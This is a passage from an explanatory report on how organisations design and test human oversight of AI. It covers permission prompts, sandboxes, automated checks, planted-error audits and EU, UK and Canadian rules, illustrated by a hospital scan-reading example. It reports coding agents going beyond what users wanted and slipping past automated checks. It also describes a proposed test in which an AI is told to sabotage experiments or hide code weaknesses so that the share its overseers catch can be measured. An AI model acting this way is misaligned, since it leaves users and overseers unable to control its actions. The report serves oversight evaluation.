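The best support for this is Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. People evidently engage more with a plan, although some may reject it simply because they have changed their minds. As well as being fewer, prompts must make the danger easier to see, because even early in a session the testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands.

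Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve each of an agent's actions. The company would benefit commercially if regulators followed this advice, but the results with its testers suggest that such a requirement would achieve little.

Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes two kinds for the company's coding agent, Codex. A sandbox determines where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more generally that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is.

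OpenAI's figures suggest that an agent can do most of its work inside such limits. In internal use, an automated reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to go beyond the sandbox, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. If both figures describe the same work, only about 8% of actions needed review. The figures show that the limits are practical, but they do not measure how much harm the limits prevented.

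People also loosen limits that get in their way. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed simply relied on the agent's default controls. An organisation that relies on limits must therefore decide who may loosen them.

### Making actions reversible

An agent's mistake does less damage if an overseer can undo it, even when it is discovered late. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents are irreversible. But agents take many actions, and if the irreversible ones were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one that was irreversible. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as writing to customers, where a person could approve them individually.

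Undoing an action also leaves its cause in place. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, they attributed the failure to a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The hospital's programmer could withdraw the faulty warning in a minute, but the agent might make the same assumption about the blur scale on a new attempt. She also couldn't undo the harm to a patient whose blurred scan a radiologist had already misread.

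### Automated checks

The automated check in Anthropic's experiment caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Real work is harder to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them and mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would block about 48 actions at these rates, 8 of them dangerous. A person could review 48 actions properly, but not 10,000.

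However, Claude Code doesn't send every blocked action to a person. Usually the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The check therefore replaces much of the human oversight instead of directing it. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Asking the user could have prevented this error.

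Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

False alarms matter because people abandon checks that interrupt them too often. OpenAI has an AI review every code change made inside the company, and considers correct warnings more important for the reviewer's usability than finding every fault. That is sensible for everyday code, but more false alarms would be worth tolerating when the AI reviews code for software that a hospital uses to find bleeds.

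### Reviewing a sample of finished work

An organisation can also choose some completed tasks and have someone reconstruct how the agent did them. The fruit-fly case and the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied show what such a review can find. In the failed runs, the record often already contained evidence against the error. But the annotator knew that every run had failed. A reviewer with a mix of successful and failed runs would have to work out which ones to doubt, and none of these studies measured how well people do that.

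A purely random sample of tasks would contain many trivial edits, so the hospital might add every task that involved the reading list or patient records. The reviewer would also need to check more than the agent's plan, tests and report. For the blur warning, all three agreed with one another, so a reviewer would discover the fault only by checking the scanner's actual scale or opening a blurred scan.

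## How can an organisation tell whether its oversight works?

To tell whether its oversight works, an organisation has to compare its overseers' decisions with the correct answers. If it only checks that safeguards are in place, it can wrongly conclude that they are effective. The hospital could show an inspector a training certificate for every radiologist, a working stop button and a written policy on automation bias, even if its radiologists missed most of the AI's errors.

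### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect auditors to work somewhere between two extremes. One extreme is a checklist drawn from Article 14 of the AI Act. In their examples, the auditor checks whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

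The other end is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the AI for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two arrangements, such as two kinds of explanation, to see which helps more.

| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | The hospital has a stop button and a training course | How often these radiologists catch these errors under these conditions |
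| What it can miss | Whether anyone notices a wrong reading | Errors and working conditions outside the test |
| Main cost | An auditor's time with documents and staff | Research specialists, overseers' working hours and known correct answers |
| How to game it | Run a ten-minute course and tick "trained" | Test the best radiologist on obvious errors on a quiet morning |

A checklist is easy to complete but hard to write. Article 14 does not specify how long an overseer may work without a break or which skills she needs, and an auditor could keep adding such items indefinitely. The results of empirical tests may not carry over from one workplace to another, and a software update or a change of staff can make them out of date.

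With either method, the auditor needs a standard to judge against. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, especially if auditors accept justifications written afterwards. A hospital that gave its radiologists one minute per scan could later argue that longer checks would have delayed patients. This would be harder to argue if the hospital had written down a target before it started. Manheim and Homewood suggest that developers choose measures of success, and dates for reviewing them, while planning the system.

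Langer and colleagues propose combining the two methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a clear but misleading result is more worrying, because a hospital with ineffective oversight could tick every box and never run the test. It seems better to use the checklist first to rule out arrangements that can't work, such as one with no way to override the AI, and then test the rest.

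### What to measure

In the Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues, the working group on evaluation suggests measures for five parts of an oversight arrangement. The hospital examples here are additions:

| Part | The group's suggested measures | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, overall indicators of success, costs | Delayed treatments, and the cost of a second reader |
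| Overseers | Knowledge of the field, the AI and the oversight task; motivation; efficiency; mental load | Whether radiologists know that the AI does badly on blurred scans |
| AI system | Performance with and without oversight | Wrong readings before and after the radiologist's check |
| Support tools | Ease of interpretation, effectiveness in detection, predictive performance | The share of blurred scans that set off the blur warning |
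| Interventions | Time to resolution, coverage of delegation, agreement with protocols | Hours between a radiologist's report of a fault and a decision on it |

Most of these measures describe conditions for good oversight, and only a few, such as performance with and without oversight, show whether it reduces errors. The others are useful for explaining a bad result. If a hospital's radiologists miss half of the AI's errors on blurred scans, these measures can help it find out whether the radiologists lacked knowledge, had too much to do or never saw a warning.

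The group also recommends combining numbers with qualitative methods. Suppose overrides fall by a third in a month. The organisation can't tell why from the log, but a radiologist might mention in an interview that the new override form takes four minutes to fill in.

For organisations with no other quantitative method, Manheim and Homewood offer a simple formula:

coverage × detection × remediation

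If radiologists check 90% of readings, detect 80% of the errors in them and correct 90% of those in time, they correct about 65% of all errors, or about 32 of the hospital's 50 a day. A high detection rate does little good if nobody checks the output or acts on the errors found. The formula doesn't count false alarms, so a radiologist who wrongly changes 95 correct readings a day gets the same score as one who wrongly changes none.

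### Why an override rate says little

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that overseers replace with their own decision. It is easy to calculate from a log, but a low rate can mean either that the AI is good or that nobody is checking its outputs.

Suppose three radiologists each check 1,000 readings and override 20 of them, so that all three have an override rate of 2%:

| | AI errors | Justified overrides | Mistaken overrides | Errors missed | Wrong readings sent out |
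|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful radiologist | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Usual AI, radiologist who catches only obvious errors | 50 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Usual AI, radiologist who overrides at random | 50 | 1 | 19 | 49 | 68 |

The first additional figure to collect is the share of overrides that were justified. This takes little work, since somebody has to check only 20 readings for each radiologist. The share is 5% for the radiologist who overrides at random, which makes that radiologist easy to identify. The other two are harder to tell apart, at 90% and 75%.

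To tell those two apart, the hospital needs to know how many accepted readings were wrong. A random sample of 300 accepted readings would contain, on average, fewer than one error for the careful radiologist and about 11 for the one who catches only obvious errors. Checking the sample at five minutes per reading would take 25 hours.

The sample must be random. Hospitals often learn whether a reading of a scan was correct from a second opinion or later surgery, and a reading that a radiologist overrode is more likely to be checked this way than one she accepted. A hospital that relied on such follow-up would learn much more about her overrides than about the errors she missed.

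Changes in the override rate over time can also help show whether oversight works. If the AI gets worse after a new scanner setting, an attentive department should override it more often, so a flat override rate would be a bad sign. Reading times can reveal a radiologist who approves scans too quickly to have looked at them, although a long reading time doesn't prove that she looked.

Spain's agency for AI supervision, AESIA (2025), recommends that systems log both the action the AI proposed and the one the responsible person took. Without both entries, an organisation can't calculate even how often people override the AI. Managers should be wary of setting a target for this rate, because radiologists who have to override 3% of readings, for example, can do so by changing details that make no difference to the patient.

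### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the hospital believes that its radiologists catch about 80% of the AI's errors and wants to estimate the true rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual approximation for the number of errors it must examine is:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 61.5

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Rounding up gives 62 errors. Because only 5% of readings are wrong, the hospital needs about 62 / 0.05 = 1,240 ordinary readings with known correct answers to find 62 errors.

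The AI produces 1,240 readings in little more than a day, but establishing the correct answers would take more than 100 hours at five minutes per scan. Even then, if the radiologists caught 50 of the 62 errors, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 89%.

The numbers rise quickly when the hospital asks for more:

| What the hospital wants to know | Errors to examine | Ordinary readings to check |
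|---|---|---|
| The department's hit rate, within 10 points | 62 | 1,240 |
| The department's hit rate, within 5 points | 246 | 4,920 |
| The hit rate for missed bleeds alone, within 10 points | 62 | 6,200 |
| The hit rate of each of ten radiologists, within 10 points | 620 | 12,400 |
| The department's hit rate within 10 points, after the AI improves to 0.5% errors | 62 | 12,400 |

The row for missed bleeds again assumes that 10 of the 50 daily errors are missed bleeds and 40 are false alarms. The basic sample of 1,240 readings would include only about 12 missed bleeds, so an estimate based on them could be off by more than 20 percentage points. A hospital could therefore have a respectable overall figure but know very little about missed bleeds, the errors that matter most.

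The last row shows that a better AI makes oversight harder to evaluate. Correct readings are much more common than errors, so the basic sample would be enough to estimate a false alarm rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points. The hospital should report that rate alongside the hit rate.

### Planted errors

A hospital can avoid searching through 1,240 readings by inserting 62 errors for which it already knows the correct answers. The radiologists need about five hours to read the 62 extra scans.

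Airports have long used this method, called threat image projection, in baggage screening. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and the software then reveals that the threat was fake or that the screener missed it. Screeners get practice and immediate feedback, and supervisors can see which kinds of object screeners overlook.

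The method also means that screeners see threats more often. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so this could improve vigilance for real weapons. But a high score on inserted pictures is only indirect evidence that it does. Real bombs in luggage are so rare that an airport can't check whether its best scorers would also find more of them. Screeners may also recognise pictures they have seen before. Covert tests, in which an inspector carries a dummy weapon through the checkpoint, are slower but cover more of the process, including the bag search.

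Planted errors show how well reviewers catch the AI's real errors only if the two are similar. The hospital's best source of realistic examples is its own record of past mistakes, but that record leaves out every error that nobody noticed. The planted errors will therefore tend to be easier to catch than the real ones, and the measured hit rate will probably be too high.

More seriously, a planted error could hurt someone. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, but only in test environments, because in live use it could lead to a real error. The provider builds the mode, and the organisation using the system runs it before release and in training. In one AESIA example, an AI proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and give the correct one.

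This is safer, but people who know they are being tested probably look harder than usual. The hospital could get closer to normal conditions by adding old, anonymised scans to the live reading list, each with a wrong AI reading. No patient would be waiting for the result, and the software would have to stop the report before it reached an emergency doctor. The hospital should never put a false reading on a current patient's scan, because the radiologist might miss it and the software might fail to correct it.

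Even when the test scans are old, real patients wait while a radiologist reads them, so the hospital should suspend the test when the list is long. Staff should know that planted errors exist, though not which scans contain them, and how the hospital will use the results. If it disciplines someone over a few misses, radiologists have a reason to hunt for the test scans, and so few cases are weak evidence about an individual's performance anyway.

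AI companies can run a related test on the people and software that oversee their research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose placing an AI in a sealed copy of the company's systems and telling it to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses in code or manipulate test results. The company then reports the percentage of these attempts that its oversight catches, overall and for each kind of task. The test can't show how often an AI would attempt sabotage without being told to, and a sealed copy never exactly matches the real systems.

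### Results with and without the overseer

An overseer with a high hit rate can still make the final results worse if she spoils more readings than she fixes. The hospital can check for this without removing her from any case if its log contains both the AI's reading and the final report, because the AI's reading is what would have gone out without her.

Comparing results with and without the radiologist requires checking only the readings she changed, because the result is the same wherever she accepted the AI's reading. The earlier radiologist, who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 10% of correct readings, changes 135 readings a day. An independent panel that checked those 135 scans would find 40 improvements and 95 new mistakes. Without looking at the other 865 scans, the panel could conclude that she adds 55 errors a day. It should also record which changes involved a missed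 bleed, since her threshold looked nearly ideal once missed bleeds counted ten times as much.

The panel would learn nothing about the 10 errors she accepted, so this comparison can't replace a hit rate, only add to it. It also can't show whether she would do better without the AI. To find that out, the hospital needs readings she makes before seeing the AI's answer.

Chan and colleagues recommend comparing how people alone, AI alone and the two together perform on AI research tasks. They point out that the result depends on how the people and the AI work together. A better joint result suggests that review adds something if the person mostly reviews the AI's work, but it gives no information about oversight if the two mostly do separate parts of the job. Such studies are expensive because they need skilled participants, and the results vary with the participants' expertise and the choice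 of tasks.

To compare two oversight designs, the hospital could turn a new warning display on for randomly chosen days and leave it off on the others. Every patient would still have a radiologist, and the hospital would learn whether the display helps under normal conditions. It would need to record correct answers the same way on both kinds of day.

### When did somebody find the defect?

Some mistakes come to light only months later. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies keep track of this for research work done by AI, such as changes to code, analyses of experiments and logs of how a training run was monitored. For a random selection of outputs, a company would record:

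- whether a person reviewed the output, and how
- how much AI helped with the review
- what defects the output had, and how serious they were
- when somebody found each defect: during review, after review but before the output went into use, or afterwards

The company would then report the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery, separately for each level of severity.

Suppose a company examines 1,000 AI-written code changes and learns of 60 defects. Reviewers found 45 of them, later tests found 10, and 5 emerged after release. The reviewers caught at most 75% of the defects, because any still hidden would lower that figure. The catch rate for the latest months will also look too high, since their late defects haven't surfaced yet.

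Chan and colleagues rate this measure as harder to put into practice than most of their others. People may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and many outputs are partly human work. Companies may also use "review" to mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit. Tests designed to find human mistakes may miss the kinds that AI makes. Companies may hesitate to publish the results because they could reveal poor oversight.

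The hospital could also use this idea by recording who discovered each wrong reading, whether the reporting radiologist, a second reader or a doctor treating the patient on a later visit. If reporting radiologists began to catch fewer of the errors and doctors treating returning patients more, that would be a warning even if the total number of known errors stayed the same.

### Templates and maturity levels

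An organisation has to describe its oversight arrangement before it can test it. Gaube and colleagues provide a template with three parts, covering the task layer, the oversight layer and the four steps of the oversight cycle. The user completes the last two parts separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, but can leave out whatever isn't relevant.

Some of the prompts are likely to reveal problems. One is about how often monitoring takes place. If the clinical safety officer answers "monthly" and a new scanner setting causes five extra errors a day, about 150 errors could build up before anyone looks at the pattern. Another is about how the oversight tools might fail, for instance by showing old data.

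Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and report that it brought out risks they might otherwise have overlooked. Small teams of the researchers completed it themselves, using their own expertise in each field, so the trial shows that specialists can fill in the template usefully, but not that a hospital would get the same benefit or that its radiologists would catch more errors afterwards. Under the entry for decisions in the hiring example, overseers rely on their training, duties and discretion, which leaves an auditor no clear rule to compare their decisions with.

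Manheim and Homewood propose a shorter form for each method of control or oversight. The form covers which risks the method addresses, when it operates, what people do, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail, and how and when someone will review it. They also want organisations to argue that the method is sufficient for the risk, since stating that a human is in the loop doesn't demonstrate this. That argument may stop being valid when the system is used differently. For example, the safety plan for a self-driving car might assume that a passenger could take the wheel if a sensor fails. The plan no longer works if the owner starts using the car to transport children.

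They also adapt part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model into five levels:

| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't define risks, or uses controls without measuring them; publishes no account of its process |
| 2 | Publicises some measures, but has a patchy view of the risks and leaves key ones unaddressed |
| 3 | Publicly and correctly matches risks with methods, but doesn't monitor all the important ones |
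| 4 | Publishes suitable measures and their trade-offs, but covers only some stages of the system's life or lacks continuous monitoring and planned reviews |
| 5 | Covers all appropriate risks, including those known from similar systems; publishes its measures before even internal use; monitors for new risks and uses |

Manheim and Homewood would treat any controls at level 1 as "safety-washing", because such controls give false assurance. The levels make it harder for an organisation to present one approval button as a complete safety programme. But an organisation's level depends heavily on what it publishes, and no level requires a particular hit rate. A hospital with mediocre radiologists could rank high if its public documents were excellent, while one that tested its radiologists every month but published nothing would rank low. Manheim and Homewood think the levels can be used alone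 or alongside a broader review, but an auditor should also ask for measured results.

### The draft European standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the AI Act. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A standard on human oversight could therefore determine what many providers test.

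DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft, prEN 18229-3, in Germany on 7 August 2026 as part three of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Comments closed on 7 October 2026. Late in 2025, AESIA still expected a single standard to cover human oversight, logging and transparency, but human oversight now has its own part. According to DIN, the draft applies to every sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

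The table of contents published by DIN divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. It lists clauses on the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. Other clauses cover how an overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the draft has clauses on reviewers' competence and independence and on technically preventing the release of unreviewed identifications.

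One clause concerns testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. The clause is less than a page long, which is too short to set out a detailed test for every kind of system. Providers will probably still have to decide how many errors to plant, how hard those errors should be to spot and whom to test. A provider can test a system that reads medical scans with volunteers in its own offices, but the result may not hold for a tired radiologist in a busy hospital.

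The draft may not need a second vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that key AI standards could go straight to publication if the public enquiry vote was positive. That saves time but removes one chance to object. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

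EN 18286, a related standard on quality management for providers of high-risk AI, is further along. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

### The Spanish guide

Until the oversight standard is final, AESIA's non-binding guide is one of the more practical sources of advice. The agency developed it with participants in Spain's AI sandbox, where companies try out compliance under official supervision, and last revised it on 10 December 2025.

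The guide suggests measures for each paragraph of Article 14, using an insulin pump and a system for granting social aid as examples. AESIA recommends that a person usually validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, and that organisations assess what staff have learned from their training. The two recommendations belong together because approval is most likely to become a formality when there is a lot to approve.

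AESIA's advice combines an empirical test, the forced error mode, with a list of 32 documents. For forced errors, the list includes the provider's manuals describing the function but not the test results. A hospital that adopts the guide should therefore add a document recording how many errors it planted, how many its radiologists caught and how many correct readings they rejected.

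## How much oversight does a given use need?

Following AESIA's advice to have a person validate every action of a high-risk system would take more than 83 hours of radiologists' time a day at the example hospital. The AI Act itself is more flexible, because it requires oversight that suits the use and leaves providers and deployers to work out how much is needed.

### Risk, autonomy and context

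Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act gives no scale for measuring these factors and no method for weighing them against each other. In ordinary terms, risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Autonomy is how much the system does before anyone can stop it. Context is who uses the system, on whom, and under what conditions.

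| | Spam filter | Hiring tool | Scan reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A lost message, usually still in the junk folder | A suitable person loses an interview, and one group may lose more often than others | A missed bleed delays surgery |
| Autonomy | High, since it moves messages without asking | Depends on whether a manager considers every applicant or only the top scores | Low if a radiologist reads every scan, high if "clear" scans skip the radiologist |
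| Context | A private mailbox whose owner can look for a missing message | Many applicants, who can't see their scores | Emergency patients, night shifts, staff who can also read the images |
| Oversight that might fit | The user looks in the junk folder now and then | A person considers each applicant, and a technician compares groups | A radiologist checks individual readings, and safety staff look for patterns |

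The spam filter has the most autonomy of the three and needs the least oversight, because its mistakes do little harm and the user can undo them. It isn't a high-risk system, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it, but the same reasoning is useful. If the hospital put that filter on the mailbox where family doctors send urgent referrals, a lost message could delay a patient's treatment by weeks. Somebody should then check the junk folder every day, even though the software is the same.

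Sometimes the three tests conflict. A system that sorts emergency patients within seconds is risky, which is a reason to have a person approve its decisions, but the patients may not have time to wait. The hospital could instead set limits on the system beforehand and review its decisions every day. Whether that is enough is a matter of judgment that Article 14(3) doesn't settle.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

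Article 14 sets a minimum number of human overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a watch list. Under its fifth paragraph, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

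Requiring two checkers protects people against false matches. If the system wrongly flags 50 people a day and a checker wrongly confirms 10% of them, a single checker would let through 5 false matches a day. Two checkers whose mistakes were independent would let through one every two days. Real checkers would do worse, because both look at the same pair of photographs and a close resemblance could fool them both. The rule does nothing about people the system fails to recognise, since no match reaches the checkers.

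The two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, and a false match there can lead to an arrest. A stadium owner looking for banned fans must still meet the requirement, although a wrongly identified fan may only miss a game. The rest of Article 14 still applies to the exempted uses.

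### Adding a person doesn't lower the risk category

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by having someone approve whatever its system produces. Because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, it "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to the passage quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

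The law firm Arthur Cox describes human oversight as a requirement that high-risk systems have to meet. If adding a reviewer instead took a system out of the high-risk category, the company would no longer have any duty under Article 14 of the EU AI Act to make the review effective.

There are narrow exemptions for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. A provider can rely on one if the system:

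- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already completed
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person reviews it properly
- prepares for an assessment

How people work with the system can help show that it does one of these things, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. A system that profiles people remains high-risk even then. In the Commission's examples, software that schedules interviews or extracts information from CVs can qualify for an exemption, while software that scores applicants' answers is high-risk. The hiring tool in the earlier example therefore stays high-risk even if the manager watches every recording.

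The European Commission describes the guidelines as a non-binding draft and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a blog post by a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have adopted one as of early December.

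### Canada ties human involvement to impact

Canada's federal government uses a more explicit scale. Under the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, a department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, where effects on people are mostly reversible and brief, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

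A department can therefore find out early whether it will need people to make the decisions, and budget for them. But the requirement jumps at level III, from possibly no human review of individual cases to a person deciding every case. Having the final say doesn't guarantee that this person will notice the system's mistakes. In Michigan, staff involvement in fraud cases didn't prevent thousands of false findings.

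### UK law asks whether the involvement is meaningful

In UK data protection law, a person's involvement can change which rules apply. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated unless a person played a meaningful part in making it. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, the organisation must provide safeguards, including telling them about the decision and enabling them to contest it and obtain human intervention.

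The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at human involvement in employers' recruitment decisions. Under its *Meaningful human involvement* test, a person must be able to really influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most employers believed they met this test, but the ICO often saw signs that managers paid little attention to candidates with low scores.

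In the ICO's case study, a tool labels candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review all of them, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. A single recruitment round can therefore include human decisions about some people and automated decisions about others.

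In the earlier example, the manager would need about 33 hours to watch the ten-minute recordings from all 200 applicants. The ICO says employers can either arrange meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The second option may be more honest for a company that was never going to pay for those 33 hours, and it lets rejected applicants have a person reconsider their case.

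The UK and EU approaches classify different things, which is why they look contradictory. The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. A reviewer can change it under the UK rule, which classifies individual decisions by how they are made. The EU also has a rule about individual decisions, in Article 22 of its data protection regulation, so a hiring tool there can be subject to both that rule and the AI Act.

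What counts as "meaningful" human involvement in Britain could still change. In the Data Protection Act's parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) lets the government specify by regulation when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. The government could use this power to exclude quick approvals or to accept them.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, proposed a new AI law and an independent regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee wants light duties for uses such as shopping and planning social events, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and bans on some others, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). This is closer to the EU's approach than to current UK law.

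The committee also said that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to act on that view. Tom Crick is a chief scientific adviser in the UK government but was writing in a personal capacity.

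None of this is law yet. The government had two months to respond and made no commitments by the deadline, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry.

### Which 300 scans should the radiologists check?

Even an organisation that knows its legal duties may not have enough staff to review everything. Suppose the hospital's radiologists have time to check 300 of the 1,000 daily scans, and the hospital uses the AI's readings of the other 700 unchecked. As before, 50 readings are wrong and the radiologists flag 80% of the wrong readings they check.

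If the radiologists choose the 300 scans at random, the sample contains 30% of the errors, or 15, and they catch 12. If software ranks the scans by how likely the AI is to be wrong and places 80% of the errors in the first 300, those scans contain 40 errors, and the radiologists catch 32 with the same skill and effort. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, similarly points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

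The table also counts correct readings that the radiologists wrongly change, using the earlier false alarm rate of 10%. The last column applies the earlier penalty points, 10 for each error left uncorrected and 1 for each correct reading wrongly changed.

| Scans checked | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct readings spoiled | Total wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
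| 300 at random | 12 | 38 | 28.5 | 66.5 | 408.5 |
| 300 by ranking | 32 | 18 | 26 | 44 | 206 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 105 | 195 |

The ranked review produces the fewest wrong readings of the four, fewer even than checking every scan, because radiologists have fewer chances to change a correct reading to a wrong one. When missed bleeds count for more, checking every scan is slightly better, but it takes more than three times as much work. The hospital might reasonably use the saved hours to give its radiologists more time for each doubtful scan.

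A ranking must order cases by the chance of an error, not by the AI's output. The manager in the ICO's case study ranks her work by score instead. She checks the people the tool scores highly and neglects those it may have wrongly rejected, so she is least likely to see the errors that do most harm to applicants.

### The scans that nobody checks

In the ranked arrangement, the 700 unchecked scans still contain 10 errors a day, an error rate of 1.4%. The rate is 13% among the 300 scans that the radiologists check, so choosing those 300 looks sensible. But the hospital can know the 1.4% rate only if somebody has looked at the other 700.

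The danger is greatest when the ranking relies on the AI's own confidence. Suppose a new scanner setting makes the AI miss 20 more small bleeds a day while still assigning high confidence that those scans are clear. All 20 go unchecked. The radiologists still catch 32 errors a day, and every figure in the monthly report stays the same.

The unchecked errors could also fall mostly on one group. If the AI is confidently wrong mainly about patients who have recently had surgery, they would bear most of the remaining risk. Retraining the AI only on readings that the radiologists checked wouldn't help those patients much, because few of their scans would be included.

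Checking a random sample of the lower-ranked scans gives some protection. The hospital could use 270 of its 300 places for the highest-ranked scans and 30 for scans drawn at random from the other 730. If the 30 ranked scans they replaced used to contain two errors a day, the radiologists would miss a little over one more error a day. They would normally find about 12 errors a month in the random sample, and about 32 after the scanner change. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

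Even so, the faulty setting could cause 600 more missed bleeds in that month. A sample can reveal a problem among the unchecked scans, but it protects hardly any of those patients. The hospital would also need to watch for patients who return with a bleed that the AI missed.

### A trial that matched readers to risk

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women tested giving some cases more human attention than others. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the AI's score.

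Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no more false alarms. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial had shown 44% fewer readings. This is close to the 45% reduction expected if a tenth of the women had a second reader, which would average 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

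This is strong evidence that a hospital can reduce human reading without finding fewer cancers. But the trial changed both the number of readers and the information they had, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from directing attention to high-risk mammograms. It also didn't measure how often radiologists corrected the AI. If the AI gave a low score to a mammogram with cancer, the only radiologist who read it could see that score and might have found it reassuring.

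The trial had two protections that the example hospital lacks. A radiologist read every mammogram, though those with low scores got less attention. The researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which revealed some mistakes that neither the AI nor the radiologists had noticed. A hospital that leaves 700 scans a day unread can't rely on this trial to show that its arrangement is safe.

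### How much review does a reliability target require?

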